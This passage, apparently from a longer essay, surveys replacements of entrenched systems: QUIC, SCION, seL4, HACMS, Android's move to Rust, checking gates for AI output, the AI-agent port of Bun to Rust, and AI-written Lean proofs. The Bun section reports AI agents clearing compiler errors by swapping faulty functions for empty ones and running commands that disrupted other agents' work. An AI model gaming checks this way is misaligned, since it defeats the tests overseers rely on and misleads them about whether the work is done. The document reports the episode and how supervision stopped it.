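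Google got round the problem in another way with QUIC, which its engineers began developing in 2012 and the IETF standardised in 2021. QUIC does the same job as the older Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), putting data in order and resending any that goes missing. TCP is hard to improve because it is part of every operating system, and because firewalls and address translators often discard TCP packets with unfamiliar features.

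QUIC travels inside UDP, a simple protocol from 1980 that most of this equipment already lets through. It also encrypts nearly everything in its packets, which prevents equipment makers from building products that depend on the details and block later changes. Browsers and apps contain their own copies of QUIC, so developers can update it without waiting for a new operating system.

Users benefit from QUIC straight away. Setting up a new secure connection usually takes two round trips between browser and server with TCP but one with QUIC, which saves a tenth of a second if a round trip takes that long. QUIC also gives each connection its own identifier, so a download can continue when a phone leaves Wi-Fi and its address changes. That solves part of the mobility problem without changing IP. Google could introduce QUIC on its own because it owned both a popular browser and popular websites,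 and a browser can go back to TCP if QUIC is blocked.

### SCION in Swiss finance

SCION is a more fundamental change because it replaces BGP, the system through which Pakistan Telecom's false route spread. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published the design in 2011, and much of the later work took place at ETH Zurich. Networks form groups that choose their own rules and decide whose cryptographic keys to trust. Within and between groups, networks announce path segments, with cryptographic protection at every hop. The sender combines these segments into a complete path and writes it into the packet, so an outsider cannot attract the traffic with a false announcement. The sender also knows other paths in advance and can switch in less than a second when one fails. In *SCION*, Zaschke (2026) counted a median of 204 paths from ETH Zurich to each destination.

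SIX, the company that runs Switzerland's payment infrastructure, experimented with SCION from 2015 to 2018 and started a project with the Swiss National Bank and others in 2019. They announced the Secure Swiss Finance Network in July 2021. The old network was about 20 years old and connected banks to SIX but not to one another, and a single link failure could interrupt a session even if a spare link was available. SIX planned to retire the old network in September 2024. SIX (2024) reported that about two-thirds of the affected customers had connected to the new one by May of that year. Migration continued into 2025, ten years after the first experiments.

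Dorn (2026), in *SCION for the Swiss Finance Sector*, reports that the network carries 5.1 million payments a day, worth 220 billion Swiss francs, and has had no downtime since its launch. More than 90 organisations use it directly, and more than 250 financial institutions reach the payment system through it, some via service companies. Dorn works for SIX and may have an interest in reporting good results, but an outage in a country's payment system would be hard to hide.

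The banks had unusually good conditions for a switch. They were a small group with a common need, and SIX could close the old network. Switching also took little work, because a gateway at the edge of each bank's network translates between SCION and ordinary IP, so the computers behind it didn't have to change. Swiss hospitals and electricity companies have since set up similar networks.

Few networks outside such groups use SCION. Zaschke counted 242 registered networks in April 2026, about 0.3 per cent of the networks on the Internet, and only 98 of them were publicly reachable. APNIC's *SCION* (2026) attributes the low adoption to BGP's entrenched position and to carriers deciding by cost, and adds that SCION currently looks like a layer on top of BGP. SCION's developers say it can run without BGP, and academic sites have built such connections, so the dependence seems to come from how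 people install it rather than from its design. The Dutch research institute CWI, which helped set up the first public connection in the Netherlands, says nobody intends SCION to replace the existing Internet.

### Rexford and Dovrolis, sixteen years later

Rexford said in 2010 that networking researchers needed to explore designs without the constraints of the existing Internet to understand which features matter. She compared networking to the building of medieval cathedrals, many of which collapsed because the builders had no theory of structures. Some results of this research might reach the existing Internet step by step, though she did not claim that a new Internet would soon replace it. She wanted people to judge the research by how much it taught them and only secondarily by how widely it was used.

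Dovrolis judged new architectures by whether people would use them. He listed earlier clean-slate protocols that nobody had adopted and compatible ones, including IPv6, that had spread very little, while NAT and content delivery networks had succeeded. He cited the economist Brian Arthur's work on why an inferior technology can survive when its value depends on how many people use it and switching is costly. On this view, people will not adopt a better architecture unless it offers something valuable that they cannot build on the old one, even indirectly, and he had seen no example. He doubted that test networks would help, because they lack real users and real economic pressures. He also expected a new architecture to have more security holes than one that engineers had been debugging for over 30 years.

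David Reed, who had helped work out some of the Internet's early design principles, was harsher in *Future Internet Engineering* (2010). He called the enthusiasm for clean slates a bandwagon that had been useful for shaking up a bureaucracy but was now unlikely to produce good science or engineering.

Dovrolis was largely right that clean-slate designs would not replace IP. The four FIA designs have not displaced it. The changes that spread, such as OpenFlow, QUIC and SCION's gateway, met his two conditions for evolutionary research. They worked with the existing Internet, and they helped early adopters even if nobody else followed.

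But two of those three came from research that set the existing design aside, which supports Rexford's claim that the approaches are compatible. She had already named OpenFlow as an early result. Dovrolis also underestimated what GENI could do. He praised the ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor, because people used it for real work while researchers experimented on it, and OpenFlow's campus networks worked much like that. IPv6, one of his examples of failure, has reached about half of users, but it took so long that it still supports his point about switching costs.

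SCION's fast switching between paths may be the kind of new service he asked for, at least for banks. The banks' use of SCION is weaker evidence about his prediction on security holes, because a closed network with known members attracts fewer attackers than the open Internet and gives them fewer ways to attack.

Rexford's own test, understanding, is harder to apply, but software-defined networking passes it in at least one respect. Once an ordinary program controlled the traffic and the switches followed explicit rules, researchers could write down what a whole network does and check it mathematically. For example, an engineer can now prove that under the current rules no packet from a company's guest Wi-Fi can reach its payroll server.

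## Verified and memory-safe software: seL4, HACMS and Android

A proof that no packet can reach the payroll server assumes that the software inside the switches works. In a few cases, engineers have replaced software of this kind mainly to make it more trustworthy, and the replacements have been used in practice. The makers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved almost everything about a very small program. Google's Android team set out to prevent one kind of fault in millions of lines of new code.

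### What the seL4 proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. It manages access to memory and the processor and passes messages between programs, but leaves jobs such as operating a network card to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified.

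The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, the executable specification defines how, and the C code does it quickly on a real processor. For example, the abstract specification allows any program that is ready, or none, to run next. The executable specification chooses by searching a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code follows the same procedure using pointers and tightly packed data.

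A refinement proof connects the levels. Suppose the C program is in state s, and σ is a matching state of the specification. The researchers had to show that whenever the C program can move from s to s′, the specification can move from σ to some state σ′ that matches s′. If the two also match at the start, they match after every step. Researchers can then establish many properties of the C code by proving them for the specification, which is much easier to reason about.

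The proof holds no matter what other programs do, even if they are malicious. Under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

In 2009 those assumptions included the hardware, the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of C that start the system. The researchers, a group called Trustworthy Systems, have since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, to system start-up and to several kinds of processor, according to their *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*. A faulty or compromised compiler can therefore no longer invalidate the result, according to the blog microkerneldude. Each extension reduced δ, the chance that the proof's model of the machine is wrong in a way that matters, but the proof still depends on the hardware working as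 described.

The specification could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it.

### The price of the proof

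Klein and colleagues reported the following figures for the original work.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Proof, including libraries and generated parts | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines and the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, so there are about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The ratio is about 27 if we count only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covered. The proof work specific to seL4 took five times as long as designing and writing the kernel, and the whole proof effort took nine times as long.

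At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years, and probably many more. Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. One seL4 invariant is that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants and had to show that every kernel operation preserved each one. If a larger system has twice as many invariants and twice as many operations, there are four times as many combinations to check. These figures date from a time when people wrote nearly all of the proof by hand. AI can now often write such proofs for them.

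Ordinary use, including student projects, had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

seL4 lost very little speed. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a hand-tuned version in a comparable kernel, although the team had not yet verified the fast code behind that figure. In an earlier attempt at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s, researchers had finished only a fifth of their proofs after five person-years, and the simplifications they needed had made their kernel about ten times slower. Their idea was much the same, but the tools took another 30 years to become good enough.

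Changing a verified system later can take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a call that combined several existing ones, programming took a day and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Another change, to how programs reply to messages, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work, or 17 per cent of the original effort. A verified system therefore suits a job that stays the same for years, as a kernel's does but an AI model's so far has not.

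### Rebuilding a drone and a helicopter

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first tried their tools on a small quadcopter whose code was open to everyone. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Only those engineers could see the helicopter's code.

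The researchers replaced the quadcopter's software in stages. They wrote a programming language, Ivory, for flight-control code, and at an early stage had replaced half of the original control system, which was enough to fly the aircraft, AFCEA reported. On the helicopter, the engineers started with the mission computer and left the flight control computer until the last phase, planning to rebuild it for a test flight in early 2017, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016). Each rebuilt part had to work with older parts that had not yet been replaced.

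Much of the software did not need its own proof, because seL4 divided the computer into compartments and enforced rules about which of them could communicate. The camera software, for instance, could stay unverified in its own compartment. The engineers only had to show that it could not reach the controls, whatever it did.

Professional testers from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS attacked the quadcopter's software at the end of every 18-month phase. By May 2016 they had not broken into anything the HACMS team had built. In the helicopter tests, a red team had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, but could not disrupt the aircraft's operation, Fisher said in an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Before the rebuild, the same testers could have taken over the helicopter fairly easily. During a later flight, an attack compromised some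 subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the aircraft team, went further in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), saying the team had proofs that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. That claim is too strong, because the proofs cover only particular properties and depend on assumptions about the hardware. The red teams' failure is useful evidence about those assumptions, but six weeks of attacks can't rule out a flaw that a determined government might find over several years.

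DARPA says the tools have since passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that in 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier. DARPA was judging its own work, but Britain's ARIA is also building on the idea with its plan for verified firewalls.

### Android leaves its old code in place

Google had too much code to prove correct in this way. Android, its operating system for phones, contains many millions of lines of C and C++. Programs in these languages can read or overwrite memory they should not, and mistakes of this kind caused most of Android's security vulnerabilities. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust automatically prevent nearly all of these mistakes, and Rust also gives programmers the close control over hardware that an operating system needs.

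Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. It did not aim to convert the existing C and C++ code, which programmers mostly changed only to fix bugs. The following results come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety vulnerabilities |
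|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – |

The number rose slightly in 2023, when people reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds, but the share continued to fall. Google also improved its testing and its protections for old code during these years, so the new languages are not the only cause. But other projects with the same protections had no comparable change, so the languages are most likely the main cause.

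The memory-safety flaws that disappeared also tended to be more severe than others. In 2022 such flaws made up 36 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of those with the highest severity rating.

### Why the share falls without a rewrite

Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. People find and fix flaws as code ages, so if the average flaw lasts λ years, the fraction left after t years is roughly

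e^(−t/λ)

Google used a mean flaw lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years in a simulation based on numbers similar to Android's. At that rate, e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, of the original flaws remain after five years, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

Suppose programmers add unsafe code that brings 400 new flaws a year, and each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. The total settles at 400 × 2.5, or 1,000, because at that level people remove flaws as fast as programmers add them. If all new code becomes memory-safe, the total falls to 135 after five years and 18 after ten, even if nobody rewrites the old code. If the team instead rewrites everything more than five years old but continues to add unsafe code, 865 flaws remain, because the old code held only 135 of the 1,000.

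This is a strong argument against rewriting old code first, and it agrees with Spolsky's point about the bug fixes that old code contains. But the lifetimes come only from flaws that somebody found, so the data leave out flaws that are still hidden, and better search tools could find many of them. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a single update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities. Between 2019 and 2022, the figure was about 20 a month. If a fifth of the vulnerabilities fixed in November 2026 were memory-safety flaws, that update fixed about 40 of them, more than Google projected for the whole of 2024. The two counts may not cover the same components, but the number of memory-safety flaws won't necessarily fall just because their share of all vulnerabilities does.

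By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which programmers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but even the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range is only about one per million. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because much of the Rust code is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

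Google expected better security from Rust, but it also got faster development. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes spend 25 per cent less time in review than similar C++ changes, and programmers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. For new code, the safety tax therefore seems to be negative. Google did have to train programmers and pay for tools that let Rust and C++ work together, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

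### A small core and a short specification

seL4's makers kept the part they had to trust small. They moved device drivers and decisions about memory out of the kernel, and they mostly avoided letting one kernel operation interrupt another, because proofs about interleaved operations are much harder. Android is enormous, but Rust confines the risky operations to blocks that programmers must mark as unsafe. These blocks contain about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, so reviewers know where to look. The software for one short-range radio system had only two such blocks.

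The specifications were short compared with the behaviour they governed. Memory safety is a single rule, that a program may use only the memory it is entitled to, and it is the same for a camera app and a Bluetooth driver. HACMS needed rules about which compartments could communicate, but it did not have to specify what makes a good photograph. A web browser's layout engine has no comparably short specification, because it must display millions of pages whose authors relied on undocumented behaviour.

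A fixed interface allowed the old and new code to work together. seL4's specification defines exactly how programs must encode their requests, so anyone can rewrite the code behind the interface without changing those programs. Google has also replaced a few old components outright, such as the parts of its Chromium browser that read PNG images and web fonts. Those formats have published definitions, and the rest of the browser needs only the decoded result.

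Language models have none of these advantages, but much of what they produce, such as computer programs and designs for machine parts, is far easier to specify than the models themselves.

### Checking what an AI produces

The Rust compiler rejects code that breaks its rules whether a careful engineer or an unreliable AI wrote it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applies the same idea to other engineering work. An AI that nobody has to trust proposes a result, and a separate program, called a gate, admits it only if it passes fixed checks. If the gate is sound,

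the gate admits o ⇒ o satisfies S

where o is the AI's output and S is a formal version of what the engineers require. As with the proof checkers in guaranteed safe AI, an unreliable AI wastes time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Tan tried the method on a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The case study divided the analysis into 17 pieces of work, and only one of these could use an AI's output on the basis of an automatic check. For that piece, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that draws the spar in three dimensions. Claude had no access to the gate's code or the reference design that engineers had approved. The gate ran the program under supervision, loaded the resulting shape into a fresh process, and measured features such as its outline, holes and stiffeners. Before the study, the gate had given the right verdict in all 32 trial cases, including deliberately damaged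 versions of the reference design.

Claude's program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program instead, and that version would have had to pass the same checks. Conventional software did the meshing and the stress calculations, and a person made the decisions that needed judgement.

As Tan acknowledges, one success is almost no evidence of how reliably Claude draws spars. The study is better evidence that engineers can set up such a gate for a realistic task. Its single author also approved the criteria and did not aim to certify the spar.

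### What a gate leaves uncovered

A gate checks S, but people want the requirement behind it, which is usually in ordinary language. This caused a problem in the wing-spar study. A result could pass only if the stress in the metal was below a limit and changed by no more than 5 per cent when recalculated on a finer mesh. The author knew that the stress figure would be unreliable near the fixed end of the spar and excluded that area in advance. But the highest remaining stress appeared at the opposite end, where the load was applied, and the rule had not allowed for that. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals on the finer mesh. Both figures were well below the 469 at which the metal would yield, so a hurried engineer might have accepted them. The software did not pass the result and referred it to a person.

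Here the mistake in the rule led to extra caution, but a rule that was too lenient could just as easily have let a bad design through.

Tan gives a formula for when a gate with a sound check improves on the way people did the job before:

improvement = P × (q − γ)

P is the share of jobs in which the gate admits the AI's work, and q is how often the old process would have failed on those same jobs. γ is how often work that passes the check still fails the real requirement. If P is 80 per cent, q is 3 per cent and γ is 1 per cent, the share of good results rises by 1.6 percentage points. If γ is instead 5 per cent, the share falls by 1.6 points, even though the gate applies its check without error. The formula applies only to recurring jobs, and it assumes that rejected jobs go to a process as good as the old one.

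Human reviewers can make the gap worse. If a company tells them to look only at what the gate doesn't check, a requirement that neither the gate nor the instructions cover will go unchecked. Even when each piece of work has a sound gate, the whole job can still be wrong, because a correct calculation on the wrong input gives the wrong answer.

A gate also checks an output, not the model that produced it. The wing-spar gate had to supervise Claude's program while it ran, because a program can do damage before anyone measures what it produces. An AI agent with access to email and a company's servers takes many actions that nobody could measure against a drawing, and a HACMS-style compartment suits these actions better. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth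 in importance among possible priorities. The aim of such verification is to make specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out of a system without permission, provably impossible.

That property has a short specification, and a small piece of software could enforce it whatever the model inside tried to do. But the model still needs a permitted way to send answers out, and the proof would not show that those answers were harmless.

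## Bun: a million-line rewrite by AI agents

The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, moved their existing code from the language Zig to Rust all at once. AI agents did most of the work in 11 days in May 2026. Google's Android team, by contrast, left its old C and C++ code in place and wrote new code in Rust.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the agents, is the main source for what happened. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. He therefore has an interest in making the port look good, but the code is public and outsiders have checked some of his claims.

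### The bugs behind the port

In Zig, programmers decide when a program frees each piece of memory. JavaScript engines automatically free memory that nothing uses any more. Bun has to combine the two approaches, and its programmers kept making mistakes where the two meet. For example, Bun could crash if a program reset a compressed stream while another thread was still writing to it, because the write used memory that Bun had already freed. In other places, Bun never freed the memory. In the last Zig version, every use of Bun's build tool within one process leaked about 3 MB.

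Rust frees memory automatically when a value goes out of use, and its compiler rejects most code that would use that memory afterwards. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to port it to Rust by hand, and that they could not fix bugs or add features in the meantime, which was Spolsky's objection to rewrites. Sumner had planned to impose stricter coding rules instead, but then decided to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the port.

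### Eleven days of porting

Sumner chose not to replace Bun piece by piece, as Fowler would have advised, because his team would have had to write temporary code to join the two languages. He also kept the old architecture. Each Rust file was to read like a direct translation of a Zig file, so that his colleagues could still find their way around. The work then went through five stages:

1. **Porting guide.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude wrote the answers down as rules. Agents also examined every field of every data structure to work out when Bun should free it.
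2. **Trial.** For each of three files, one agent wrote the translation, two others compared it with the original, and a fourth made corrections. In a guide to such projects, Anthropic (2026) adds that the trial exposed two serious problems before they could spread.
3. **Translation.** Up to 64 agents translated all 1,448 files, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
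4. **Compilation.** The agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors and fixed them.
5. **Testing.** They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

The agents needed supervision. Two minutes into the translation, some of them ran commands that disturbed the others' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long excuse, and the problem stopped within hours.

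Sumner kept writing and reviewing separate because he thinks an agent is too ready to accept its own code. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught a mistake in code that had compiled. The code called a library to close a connection and then freed the connection's memory. Because the library closes connections a moment later, it would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again.

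On 14 May, every existing test passed on Windows, macOS and Linux, with two types of processor tested for each. Sumner then merged the port into Bun's main code, adding just over a million lines.

At Anthropic's public prices, the agents' work would have cost about $165,000, or $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced. Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that this figure doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. It also leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after the merge. Even if the true cost was twice as high, it would probably have been less than three experienced engineers earn in a year.

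### Tests that work on both versions

Programmers often write a program's tests in the same language as the program, and many of those tests call its internal functions, which makes them useless after a port to another language. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and they check what Bun does when it runs a program, so the agents could use them unchanged on the Rust version. Willison (2026) observed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the tests could therefore act as a conformance suite. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks.

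Most projects have no test suite comparable to Bun's. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite among the requirements for repeating Bun's success, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. If the suite doesn't exist, Anthropic recommends building it first, checking that the old code passes, then breaking the code on purpose and checking that it fails.

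Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, had no existing test suite when he ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed more tests and spent four nights running them and fixing what failed.

Planting faults also gives a rough idea of how much a test suite misses. If a suite catches 95 of 100 planted faults, and the agents have introduced 400 faults of similar kinds, about 20 would get through. Bun's suite did miss some. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one), and his team had fixed them all.

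Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Programmers use assertions to check their assumptions. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust leaves the kind of assertion the agents chose, including any code inside it, out of the finished program. One of these assertions also registered a file that Bun needed for updating a web page while a programmer edits it, so the feature broke in the version for users even though it had worked in the developers' test version.

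### Kelley's criticism

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) why anyone should trust the tests to check a million lines that nobody had reviewed if the same tests had missed so many bugs in the Zig code.

Part of the answer is that the tests had less to cover this time. They only had to show that the new code did the same as the old, while Rust's compiler checked for the memory errors that the tests had missed. But code can compile and pass every test and still be wrong, as the 19 regressions show. Sumner says he read much of the code himself, but copies of Claude did most of the reviewing, and they may overlook the same things as the copies that wrote the code.

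The compiler also gives less protection in unsafe blocks, which make up about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code, a similar share to Android's. Most of these blocks are a single line, such as a call to a C library, and Sumner expects to remove some of them as the team rewrites the translated code in a more natural Rust style.

Kelley also argued that bugs go away when engineers spend time on them, and that Bun's team could have made many of its improvements in Zig. He has a good case on the program's size, because the Linux version shrank from 88 to 70 MB but only 6.8 MB of that reduction came from the port itself. The evidence on memory leaks favours Rust. After 2,000 builds in one process, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB and the Rust version used 609 MB. Sumner's team had tried to fix these leaks in Zig but never merged the changes, partly because it was harder to be sure they were correct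 without automatic clean-up.

### From merge to release

Anthropic put the port into its programming tool, Claude Code, on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. The database company Prisma had found that Bun's database connections stopped working when a paused server resumed. By Sumner's account, Prisma's engineers tested the Rust version against this fault and a memory leak, and it handled both. Prisma then put it into production.

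Other users waited much longer. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with 7 July. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Other work must have caused some of the delay, since the release also added many new features and fixed more than 2,900 issues. Reviewing changes may also have slowed the release. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's AI agent on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July.

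Bug reports continued after the release. On 4 September, Bun's developers released version 1.4.1, which fixed 202 issues. They labelled at least 15 of these as regressions in version 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. The next day, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced fixes for two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166 fixed issues.

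These numbers can't show how reliable the port is, because the developers were adding features quickly and did not record which faults came from the translation. But memory errors still occur. At least three of the faults fixed in 1.4.1 involved corrupted memory or memory that Bun freed too early. Two were in how Bun handles add-ons, which are often written in C or C++, and one was in how it handles the Windows console.

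### Ladybird and MirrorCode

Andreas Kling, who leads development of the web browser Ladybird, had done a smaller port a few months earlier. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account. Kling used AI agents to translate parts of LibJS, the browser's JavaScript engine, from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. He gave the agents hundreds of small instructions and decided himself what the code should look like.

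Kling had test262, a conformance suite that any JavaScript engine can use. He also required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and reported no regressions. Comparing outputs is a stricter check than a fixed set of tests, because any JavaScript program can serve as a new test. It suits the parts of LibJS that Kling chose, which turn a program's text into simpler instructions and should always give the same result for the same program. It is harder to apply to Bun, because much of Bun's behaviour depends on networks and timing, so its output can differ between runs.

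Both ports kept the old architecture, so the agents could look up what each piece of new code had to do. The designers of a clean-slate system don't have that help. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, comes closer to their situation. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests, but it must work out its own design. It succeeds only if its program gives exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the third or so that Epoch keeps hidden.

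| Project | Time with AI | Estimate without AI | What the new code had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 11 days until the tests passed | Three engineers for a year | Zig code and TypeScript tests |
| LibJS | Two weeks | Several months | C++ code, its exact output and test262 |
| gotree, a biology program in MirrorCode | 14 hours | 2 to 17 weeks | The original's behaviour, documentation and tests |

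Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines, for $251, and the result failed only one of 2,001 tests. That model led the benchmark with 56 per cent when it came out, but no model could rebuild the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent. The models may have seen some of the original programs in pretraining. Epoch doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised.

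MirrorCode is good evidence that AI can design a program's internals in addition to translating code. But the original program still defines everything the new one should do, and a clean-slate design that is meant to behave differently has no such reference.

### The falling cost of proof

AI has also reduced the work needed to write proofs. The original seL4 proof took about one person-year per 10,000 lines, including work on tools.

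*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one specialist in formal verification directed a group of Claude agents for five weeks, using consumer subscriptions. The agents produced more than 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, a verified compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor design. Lean's proof checker had to accept every proof, and Hickey reviewed none of them.

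Hickey measured the last five days or so most closely. In that time, the agents added almost 57,000 lines of Lean, and he worked for about 37 hours. At seL4's rate, that many lines would have taken nearly six person-years. Lines are a crude measure, since AI may write longer proofs than necessary and an operating-system kernel is harder to verify than much of what Hickey's agents worked on. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

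Other projects support the same conclusion. Hickey cites a 986,391-line Lean library on economics that one researcher produced with language models. He also cites an August 2026 result in which Claude raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on a certain line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The proof, also in Lean, took Claude about a day and a half and 31 million output tokens (fragments of text). Bun's port cost about $239 per million output tokens, including the cost of the text the agents read. At that rate, the mathematical result would have cost about $7,400.

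Hickey concludes that verification is now worth its cost, because one person can safely direct so many agents only if a machine checks their work. That is plausible, but his records don't show how much the proofs added to the cost. A ratio calculated during the project changed by a factor of 52 on a second run, and Hickey withdrew it the same day. The proofs also cover only part of the processor. In the version he submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory elements came from designs that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. He expects the first chip in May 2027, so nobody has yet tested the physical device.

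### Deciding what to specify

AI has made writing code and finding proofs much easier. Somebody still has to decide what the code should do, but a port largely avoids this work by copying the old program's behavior.

Some of those answers are wrong. When Bun connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate matches the right name. Until September, Bun's fetch function, which programs use to request web pages, could take that name from a part of the request that some programs copy from their users. One module of Node.js, the older program Bun is meant to replace, does the same, but Node's fetch function does not. Bun's developers decided the behaviour was insecure and changed it. A perfect port would have kept the fault, even one proven to behave exactly like the original.

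A new specification can also leave something out. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must return its results in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The engineer also needed to specify that the program must return the same items it received.

Hickey tries to catch such mistakes before and after the agents do their work. He first writes down in ordinary language what he wants. The agents look for gaps and contradictions and interview him about them, and only then do they write a formal specification, S. Afterwards they produce a simpler statement, S′, and Lean checks that

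S ⇒ S′

S′ may therefore omit some of what Lean has proved, but it can't add anything unproved. For example, if S is the complete specification for sorting, S′ might mention only the ascending order. The check doesn't establish whether S is what people need.

Readers also have to notice what a proof assumes. Hickey cites a Lean library of more than 90,000 lines that proves infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246, assuming another theorem is true. Mathematicians proved that theorem in the 1960s, so the assumption is harmless, but an assumption about a machine or a customer might not be.

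As code and proofs take less time to write, specification becomes a larger share of the work. Suppose a project needs 10 days to decide what a system should do, 60 to write it and 30 to prove it correct. If AI makes the writing and proving 20 times faster, they take 4.5 days instead of 90. The whole project then takes 14.5 days instead of 100, which is about seven times faster, and specification goes from a tenth of the time to more than two-thirds. Even if writing and proving took no time, the project would still need the 10 days for specification. AI can shorten those too, by drafting specifications and asking good questions, but the people who want the system have to answer the questions.

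## What the cases share and how much time a rebuild has

AI agents ported Bun in 11 days, while the switch to IPv6 is about half complete after 30 years. The table below applies the five questions about any replacement to ten cases, and the answers explain much of the difference in speed.

### Ten replacements compared

| Replacement | Old knowledge | Tests or specification | Who paid to switch | The old system meanwhile | Part by part? | Result |
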